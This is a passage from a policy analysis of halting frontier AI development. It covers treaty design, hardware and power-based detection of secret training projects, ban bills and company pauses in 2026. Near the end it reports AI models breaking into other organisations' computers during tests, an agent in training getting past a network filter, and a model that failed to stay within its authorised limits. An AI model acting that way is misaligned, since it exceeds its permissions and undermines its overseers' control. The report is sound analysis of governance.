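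This is a good argument for acting early if governments are going to act at all, but it is less reassuring about the ban itself. Few people own 16 H100s, but under the MIRI draft, foreign officials would also question scientists about their work, and governments could forbid the teaching and publication of some ideas. The intrusion would be severe for the small group of people affected.

A government might also abuse these powers, for instance by using the register of researchers to control critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the present course is worse, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence could gain unrivalled power, perhaps with only one to ten people in charge. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international checks as safeguards. Their comparison favours the treaty if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon, but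 someone who doubts that would see the treaty as creating a real risk of abuse to prevent a speculative danger.

Countries other than the United States and China have a further reason to object. They could recommend changes to the agreement, but only the Council could amend it, so their data centres would be subject to rules that the US and Chinese governments could rewrite.

### How long a ban could last

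The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues want the halt to continue until researchers have a several-year record of solving safety problems and broadly agree on methods for controlling superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might be too short, so they want governments to prepare for a long one. They admit that leaders might have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

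Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how such agreements should end. He reviewed earlier treaties, including the main nuclear agreements, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None of them specified what would have to be true for the restrictions to become unnecessary. Their terms for ending mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave early.

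A good condition for relaxing the limits would track the real danger, and governments would be able to agree on whether it had been met. Finke finds that these aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with safety, and companies could spend the wait preparing to race once the date passed. A panel of experts could judge safety better, but governments might not accept its verdict. He also considers requiring a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an accident to prolong it.

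He recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A five-year agreement may be easier to sign than an indefinite halt, but a member that wanted to resume development could withhold its consent to the conditions until the deadline.

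Without research restrictions, the limits would also have weakened by then, whether or not anyone had met the conditions. Finke assumes a cap on training compute and accepts that AI would continue to improve under it. If the cap stayed at 10^24 FLOP and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a permitted run after five years would be equivalent to a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, or half of Grok 4's training compute.

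Finke would let a member leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time and members might need to respond to an outsider's new one. The MIRI draft's notice period is meant to protect the remaining members from the one that leaves. It lasts 12 months, during which the departing country must give up or destroy its large chip clusters. A government planning to race would have little reason to comply, so the clause depends on the threat of force.

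The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, one of those Finke reviewed, shows how a threat from outsiders can end an agreement even when its members are complying. From 1972, it limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, and President Bush said the treaty prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and missiles from rogue states. A future president could likewise cite a data centre in a third country as a reason to leave an AI agreement, even if China had complied fully. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

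### Controls built into chips

The MIRI draft is intrusive partly because it relies on inspectors. In *Chapter 8* of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would rely more on hardware. He separates AI that nobody should build from AI that governments should manage. An international agreement would prohibit a runaway advance to superintelligence, since a developer could escape a national ban by moving abroad. Individual countries could regulate other powerful systems as they choose.

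Chips can carry security features that software cannot easily override, like those that make a stolen phone useless. Aguirre describes chips that report their location, connect only to chips on an approved list, or do only a limited amount of computing before they need a new licence. The approved list would stop an evader from joining many small clusters into a large one. A regulator could stop a training run remotely by declining to renew the licence.

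A phone's security features only have to stop a thief, while an AI chip's would have to withstand a government with its own laboratories. Scher and colleagues think that developing features this strong would take another two to five years, so their draft begins with inspectors and physical access. The AI chips already in use lack such controls, and a country that makes its own chips could leave them out. Members would also have to agree on who issues the licences, the same problem as with the mutual switches.

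### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that governments would keep to a voluntary moratorium. Armies want some of the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing development in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect rivals to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear superpower would attack because both would be destroyed.

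A government would first spy on a rival's project. It might then covertly corrupt the training data or degrade the training run, which would be hard to trace because large runs often go wrong anyway. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. The rival could not easily protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and saboteurs could strike during construction. A government that expected this would have little reason to bid for dominance.

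Much of Hendrycks and colleagues' criticism of a moratorium does not apply to the MIRI draft, which includes inspections and the use of force. They also want governments to agree on how escalatory each type of attack is, to build data centres far from cities, and to let rivals inspect them so that nobody sabotages an ordinary commercial service. Each of these measures would make deterrence more like an arms-control agreement. The main difference is that their plan could start before governments reach an agreement.

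The comparison with nuclear weapons has a serious weakness. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the danger appears, when a government can only guess how capable a rival's model will be. Even developers can't reliably predict this for their own models. A government may act too late if it waits for proof, or start a war over a harmless training run if it acts early. Destroying a data centre also leaves behind any copies of the model stored elsewhere and the people who know how to train another.

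Sabotage works better against a large state project than against the smaller rogue actors raised in the objection to bans. A saboteur has to find the target first, and the threat of sabotage may not deter a terrorist group. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and would deal with such groups by tracking chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models. Those measures overlap with the ones in the MIRI draft and face the same problems, since chips can be smuggled and the compute needed to develop dangerous models is falling.

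*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a less resource-intensive deterrent, in which governments, companies and the public declare in advance that nobody should profit from secretly breaking an agreement on superintelligence. A future superintelligence would probably learn of this declaration from its training data. If it shared ordinary human values, it might withhold rewards from the people who had cheated to build it, or even punish them. Anyone considering cheating would have to take that possibility into account.

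An evader might respond by training its system to ignore the declaration and obey its creators. Manheim thinks this would be self-defeating, because a system that disregards promises and shared norms would be dangerous to its creators too. But an evader confident enough to violate a treaty against superintelligence would probably also be confident that it could make the system loyal. Manheim claims only that the declaration would shift incentives slightly, and there would have to be another agreement for it to reinforce.

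## Detecting a secret AI training project

Suppose a state signs an agreement like the MIRI draft and then secretly trains a forbidden model. The state runs 100,000 H100-equivalents, about half a percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, in an undeclared data centre. At the 40% efficiency assumed in earlier examples, these chips would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and could repeat Grok 4's training run in 145 days. To stop the project, other members would have to find it while the state was still collecting chips, building the site or training the model.

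*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates detection methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from those that need its approval or special rules for hardware. A state hiding a data centre will approve as little as it can, so the methods that need no access matter most at the start.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would focus on tracking chips. They think hidden data centres may be hard to find and that several small ones could increasingly work together as one, whereas few companies make the chips. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, count the chips there and install cameras to make sure none left. Someone would have to account for any chip that left the factory but never arrived.

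Records are much worse for chips sold before an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million untraced. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is ten times what the hypothetical project needs.

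The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, is more optimistic. In 2026 it published Plan A, a proposal for a deal in which the United States and China would check each other's AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and many of the others can be traced through sellers' records. If there are 20 million chips, that would leave 300,000 unaccounted for. Investigators would have to trace 99.5% to rule out the hypothetical project by counting alone. They would also have to correct for smuggling, since sellers' records give the wrong destination for the roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were smuggled into China.

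### Electricity, cooling and satellite images

The chips need power wherever they are. Assume that each H100-equivalent draws 1,000 watts and that cooling, networking and electrical losses add 30%. The hidden data centre then draws

100,000 × 1,000 W × 1.3 = 130 MW.

A real site suggests this is about right or slightly low. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computing equipment, or about 1,190 watts per H100-equivalent before cooling.

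Cryptocurrency mines also run computers day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The largest reach 500 MW, but the average is 75 MW, and the hidden data centre would draw nearly twice that. A utility would be unlikely to miss such a large customer, but it could not tell from its records what the electricity was for, since smelters, chip factories and paper mills also have steady loads. Verifiers would also need the utility to share its records, which the cheating state might forbid.

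Satellites can photograph a suspected site without the state's permission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts look for electrical substations, rows of backup generators, cooling equipment, and very large halls without the loading bays of a warehouse. They can also follow construction from month to month. In case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the images did not always match what the companies had announced. Satellite images can't show the number or type of chips inside a building, and in hot countries the substation may also be hidden indoors.

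Cooling is probably the best clue. A 10 MW data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it usually has a bank of cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a lot of cooling stands out.

The same calculation for 1,000 H100-equivalents gives 1.3 MW. A data centre of that size can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and there may be many thousands of data centres at least that large. The table shows how the traces shrink, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of what satellites can see when nobody is trying to hide the site.

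| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to repeat Grok 4's run | View from a satellite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 145 days | Clearly a data centre |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 4 years | Usually recognisable by its cooling |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 40 years | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 100 | 130 kW | 290 days | 400 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

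Satellites are therefore good at finding sites that could train a frontier model within months, but poor at finding smaller sites that would need decades to repeat Grok 4's training run yet could still break the draft treaty's limit.

The boundary in the table is uncertain because it rests mainly on one test. An automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but the data centres in the test weren't disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried to conceal its project might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be difficult.

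### Staff, whistleblowers and inspections

A secret project also needs people who know how to train a frontier model. The interviews and employment checks in the MIRI draft might reveal that several specialists had left for the same obscure institute. Builders, electricians and suppliers would also know about the site, even if not its purpose.

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and point out that governments have used them before. Someone inside the project can reveal what satellites can't, such as the model's purpose or whether the government has other sites. Both methods depend on people being able to speak safely. Biopreparat employed at least 30,000 people, yet the Soviet Union cheated for 18 years. An AI project might need only a few hundred specialists, so there would be fewer potential defectors, and the state could choose staff for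 their loyalty.

Clues from satellites or informants could lead to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. A violation would be much easier to prove than in a vaccine factory, because 100,000 AI chips in an undeclared building would violate the draft treaty whatever they were used for. But inspectors might not get in, because the draft would let China or the United States block the visit if it were the suspected state. A refusal would increase suspicion but give the state time to move the chips.

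### Training at a declared data centre

The state might avoid all these checks by training the forbidden model at a site it had declared. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise Plan A, estimate that about 99% of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Inspectors at such a site would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for users).

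One method is to look for a regular rhythm in a site's electricity use. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results before starting the next step. They use more power while calculating, so the site's consumption rises and falls about once a second. Inference lacks this rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect the rhythm with a meter outside the operator's control, even when its timing drifts.

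Kimpson and colleagues tested the meter on simulated data centres. When the operator did not try to hide training, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They then tried eight kinds of evasion. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of runs. In small experiments, an operator using this kind of evasion also needed 93% to 267% more computing power to train an equally good model.

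The daily test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so inspectors monitoring 1,000 sites would get about one false alarm a day, which would be manageable if they could visit the site. However, the simulated inference was partly guesswork, and other machinery with a regular cycle can look like training. The method also detects only training in which the chips work in step. Researchers would need to repeat the test at real data centres before anyone could rely on the 87% figure.

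Measurements closer to the chips can be more detailed. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. In another, software readings from the chip identified training with 98.2% accuracy. When the operator disguised the work, accuracy for the hardest cases fell to between 43% and 87%. Another weakness of software readings is that they come from equipment the operator controls.

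Inspectors could also check a log, kept by the operator, of what each chip did and add up the chip-hours to see whether enough are unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run. The smaller the run, the more accurate the log must be. A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% efficiency, a run the size of Grok 4's would need 347 million, so inspectors could easily rule it out. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, would need only about 700,000, or 0.3% of the site's total, so inspectors would need nearly perfect records to enforce that limit.

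Inspectors could test the log's accuracy by repeating a random sample of the work and comparing the results. They would need the operator's code and data, which companies and armies want to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose doing these checks in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

Another option is to limit the connections between chips, so that they physically can't train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the far larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. The limit is less effective against small runs, since a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half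 months.

This only works if there are no other connections. Devices called network taps could intercept the data moving between chips or between the chips and their users. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* says the taps must intercept nearly all of this data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both governments trust. Inspectors could later use the fingerprints to check the operator's records. Some signals might still get out by other physical routes, so the taps would supplement inspections, not replace them.

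### On-chip attestation and readiness

With on-chip attestation, a chip reports its location or activity and signs the report with a secret key stored inside it. The location checks proposed for export controls are a simple version of this. A more ambitious version could let inspectors monitor a data centre from abroad without seeing the operator's code or data.

Scher and Thiergart favour putting a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip connects to. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version within two years and then fit it to existing chips.

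On-chip attestation would make it harder to move a chip secretly from a declared site to a hidden one, because the chip would stop reporting or report a location other than the declared site. Like location checks, it would miss chips that the state had already hidden, and it would fail if the state extracted the chips' keys.

The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
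| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a declared site has, and whether any leave | Available now, if the state grants access |
| Satellite images | Where large undeclared sites may be | In use, mainly for very large sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost anything the staff know | Governments have long experience |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups can't train together | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
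| Power meters | Whether a site is training or serving users | Tested in simulation |
| Repeating declared work | Whether the operator's log is true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure processors beside the chips | What each chip is doing, without a visit | Less than two years of work, as estimated in 2024 |

Published sources seem to disagree about whether verification methods are ready to use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the location of computing power, and its division between training and inference, among the things that verifiers can check now or in the near future. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research. Much of the difference comes from access to data centres. An inspector inside one can do some of what a secure chip would do, but governments dislike having foreign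 inspectors there for years.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort would include building and installing verification hardware. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. For a site like Google's in Omaha, which Epoch AI values at $9 billion, that would be $9 million to $90 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, so the work would begin before an agreement.

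### What weakens detection

A state could divide a large project among several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that data centres with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. A site of that size would draw about 6.5 MW, below the level at which the satellite test succeeded. Epoch AI has a similar concern about its own search for data centres, and told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that many sites under 100 MW could together provide a lot of computing power. But twenty sites would train more slowly than one and need more staff and equipment. Each site is also another place where an informant might work, and the discovery of one site could expose the others.

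Training methods that need less compute weaken every check based on size. If small clusters benefited fully from a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed, a project that needs 100,000 chips would need only 1,000 after about four years, and would use about as much power as a commercial building. More efficient chips also reduce power use. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents by late 2028, with 395 MW of power for computing, or about 440 watts each. At that efficiency, and with the same 30% for overheads, the hypothetical 100,000-chip project would draw 57 MW instead of 130 MW.

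A state that makes its own chips can give inspectors false production figures, which they can't check against foreign sellers' records. If Huawei made 200,000 advanced chips in a year and left a tenth off the books, the state would have 20,000 undeclared chips. Inspectors would therefore have to be inside the factories, or count the machines and specialised memory the factories use. Koopmanschap and Barten think a completely secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today, because it would have to be so large and complex. They expect this to remain true for some years.

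The analysis also assumes that each country enforces the rules competently at home. In the hypothetical case, the government itself is the rogue actor. Its police will not search for the data centre, and its tax and electricity records may be false, so the other members must rely on what they can find out for themselves.

### The chance of finding the project in time

The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is the most specific published estimate of how much computing power a government could hide. It comes from a supplement to Plan A, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, and assumes that China diverts chips skillfully, starting one year before a deal, and that the United States carries out its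 checks competently.

Applied to the stock at the end of 2025, that would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents, so the hypothetical project falls within the range. The group's median estimate for the date of its imagined deal is 1.5 million, because it expects far more chips to exist by then. That figure doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. Members of the group disagreed about the estimate and describe it as very uncertain.

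Rodriguez and Cox write that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects under Plan A. Their argument depends on Plan A letting the open projects continue. If everyone else had halted, as in the MIRI draft, even a slow covert project could take the lead.

Combining detection methods makes a secret project more likely to be found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, proposes six largely independent layers of verification, some based on chips, some on outside equipment and some on people. If six independent checks each had a 30% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%. In practice, the checks are unlikely to be fully independent, because a smaller project both uses less power and employs fewer people who might talk.

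The time available for detection matters as much as the odds. Suppose the state needs four months to build the data centre, about as long as the fastest builders have taken, and five months to repeat Grok 4's training run. If other governments have a 10% chance of finding the project in any given month, they have a 61% chance of finding it before the training run ends. With a 20% chance each month, that rises to 87%. These monthly chances are invented, but they show why a method that takes years to work, as defections from Biopreparat did, could be too slow for AI.

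A government deciding whether to cheat has to consider what would happen if it were caught, as well as its chance of finishing. MIRI points out that its rivals can miss the project many times and still succeed by catching it once. Even a 61% chance of discovery might deter a government that expected sanctions or an attack on its data centre. It would be less likely to deter one that expected only protests, or that believed a superintelligence would soon put it beyond its rivals' reach.

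## Stopping alone: national ban bills and company pauses in 2026

No governments have signed anything like the MIRI draft, so for now a restriction on frontier AI has to start with one country's law or one company's decision. In 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their own work. The objection about rogue actors applies most directly to anyone who stops alone, because every competitor is free to carry on.

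The bills followed a public campaign. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had asked in 2023 for a six-month pause, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported doing so. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of today's AI methods, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The statement did not specify which country should act first or what to do about countries that refused.

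### How much time one country could gain

If American developers stopped and Chinese developers continued, Chinese models would match today's best American ones in about half a year, given the lag described earlier.

The delay in reaching superintelligence could be longer, because Chinese developers would probably slow down once they drew level. Suppose that American developers would have needed T years to build superintelligence, and that Chinese developers, once level, progress at a fraction s of the American pace. They would finish after 0.5 + T/s years instead of T years, so the halt would gain

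0.5 + T × (1/s − 1) years.

The table applies this formula to some invented values of s and T.

| Chinese pace after drawing level | Superintelligence was 1 year away | Superintelligence was 3 years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the American pace | 6 months | 6 months |
| Two thirds of it | 1 year | 2 years |
| Half of it | 18 months | 3.5 years |

If China could keep up the American pace, the halt would delay superintelligence by only six months, however far off it was. The delay would be even shorter if American researchers who lost their jobs moved to China and sped up the work there. Six months is very little time for safety research, and afterwards the United States would no longer have a lead to bargain with.

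A British halt would achieve far less, since American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the main developer it could affect. An American halt would also cover most of the world's AI hardware, unless the owners rented their idle chips to foreign developers.

### What the two bills would forbid

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above 10^25 operations, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued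 its safety rules. Read literally, this would stop a developer from correcting a dangerous fault in a model already on sale.

The bill also covers what it calls precursors. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six listed traits. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

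Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the British bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition of superintelligence in Sobel's bill, which matches ControlAI's draft almost word for word. That draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they meant to do good or had followed a voluntary safety code. A court would have to confiscate the model's weights, code and hardware, and normally order their destruction.

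The draft would also restrict work on AI well short of superintelligence. Working on automating AI research would be an offence, with the same penalties as developing superintelligence. Work designed to materially improve an AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money, or develop weapons or similar technology, each with little or no human direction, would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Companies that supply large amounts of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers and report suspicious use.

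| | US bill | British draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence | AI that exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
| Longest prison sentence | 20 years | Life |
| Heaviest penalty for a company | Dissolution | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
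| Development abroad | Export controls, work with allies and international agreements | A duty on the government to seek a worldwide ban |

Neither bill would directly stop a foreign rogue actor. Under the British draft, activities carried out wholly outside the country are not an offence. A London company that designed a model at home and trained it in Texas would probably still be breaking the law, since a substantial part of the work would take place in Britain. If it also moved its researchers to Texas, it probably would not be breaking the law. The draft also requires the government to plan for somebody abroad building superintelligence anyway. The plans must involve the armed forces, and officials must test them every six months.

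The bills' supporters see a national ban as a starting point. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the British law as a first step toward an international agreement, and Sobel wants the government to put AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A government that has already banned superintelligence at home can at least ask other countries to follow rather than go first.

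### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Critics object that nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough for a criminal law. The American bill's changing definition gives them some support. In early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that some existing models met that test. When they introduced the bill three weeks later, their press release (in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*) described AI that "exceeds" humans across most domains. That is a higher bar, but it doesn't specify which domains count or whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert.

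Reason, a libertarian magazine, also objects to the bill's list of precursors. The sponsors claimed in their press release that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list, so if they are right, the bill would outlaw systems that people already use. Casar may well intend this, because he said there that the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI. But a voter who supports a ban on superintelligence may not realise that this bill would also make possessing some current models a crime.

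Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This argument is weaker. Laws on explosives also forbid people to keep dangerous materials before anyone gets hurt. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics say, a ban that waited for it to do damage would be useless.

Lawmakers can avoid having to measure intelligence by naming the harm a law is meant to prevent. The British draft does this, as does the American bill's clause about destroying or disempowering humanity. Under the British definition, a court would have to decide whether an AI could seriously damage national security by making bodies such as the army or the police ineffective, not whether it was cleverer than people.

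This is closer to what supporters of a ban fear, but it is still hard to apply. Nobody can safely test whether a model could defeat the army, and a fairly ordinary hacking system might qualify if it could shut down police computers across the country. The draft partly addresses this by listing dangerous skills, which evaluators can measure before a model is capable of the final harm. The Home Secretary would issue regulations on precautions, which could include thresholds for judging whether a skill had improved. The Home Secretary would also have to publish the reasoning behind them and review it at least every six months.

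Regulations can keep up with the technology better than a fixed definition can, but they leave developers uncertain, since they could face life imprisonment under rules that change often. An improvement in a skill is "material" if a relevant expert would consider it a meaningful increase, and most new general-purpose models would probably be meaningfully better than their predecessors at one of the four skills. Depending on how strictly a government applied the law, it could stop frontier development altogether or let almost all of it continue. A law that defines the forbidden system more precisely has to rely more on early signs such as compute or hacking ability, and will cover a larger number of useful systems.

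### ControlAI's case against banning data centres alone

Some legislators would restrict data centre construction rather than AI models. In March 2026, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate. It would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. It would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws.

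ControlAI opposes this kind of measure even though it wants superintelligence banned. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would find other ways to make progress, such as building in the United Arab Emirates or spending the money on better algorithms to run in the data centres they already have. They cite an estimate that training a model like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73. If cheaper computing accounts for part of this 590-fold fall, the figure overstates the progress in algorithms.

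Leahy and Alfour also call a data-centre ban unilateral disarmament. Computing power and existing AI systems are useful for war, science and business as well as for building superintelligence, so a country that gave them up would become weaker, and China would have no reason to follow. They would accept a ban on superintelligence itself in a single country. They think nobody could control such a system and it would threaten the government that allowed it, so a country would lose nothing by giving it up. Someone who thinks superintelligence can be controlled would see that ban as unilateral disarmament too.

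For everything short of superintelligence, they recommend agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that a country could commit without risk of being the only one to stop. Both ban bills would take effect without waiting for other countries. The American sponsors want an immediate pause, and the British draft would come into force three months after becoming law. The British draft fits awkwardly with ControlAI's advice to the United States, because it would restrict automated research and dangerous skills in one country alone. A possible defence is that Britain has a much smaller lead to lose.

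### What the companies did

Anthropic used to promise to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped this pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The company in effect accepted the objection about rogue actors. If every developer adopted the same condition, only the leader would ever pause, and only if its lead was significant.

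OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some work that summer, after their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted cyber tests by outside organisations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

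OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter. It stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

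Sanders's office complained in early September that the companies had taken no "meaningful steps" to back up their promises to pause. OpenAI had already stopped some training, so the complaint was too harsh if it meant the companies had done nothing. But the August pauses were short and covered only part of the work. They also followed specific security failures, which a company has commercial reasons to fix whatever its rivals do. They are weak evidence that a company would stop for months because a model was becoming too capable.

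Competitors did not hold back their products when OpenAI stopped. Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. These announcements don't show how much training either company was doing at the time.

Anthropic's next delay was more deliberate. According to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to improve later ones. If Anthropic leads Chinese developers by half a year, that delay is about a quarter of its lead. Six weeks could be its whole lead over an American rival, since OpenAI matched Grok 4 within about a month of its release.

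The effect of the delay also depends on how fast AI is developing. Reason cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. At the new rate, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did before. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models while it waits.

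Amazon showed no sign of joining in. On 1 December, the day after Amodei's announcement, Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters.

### Pacing development together

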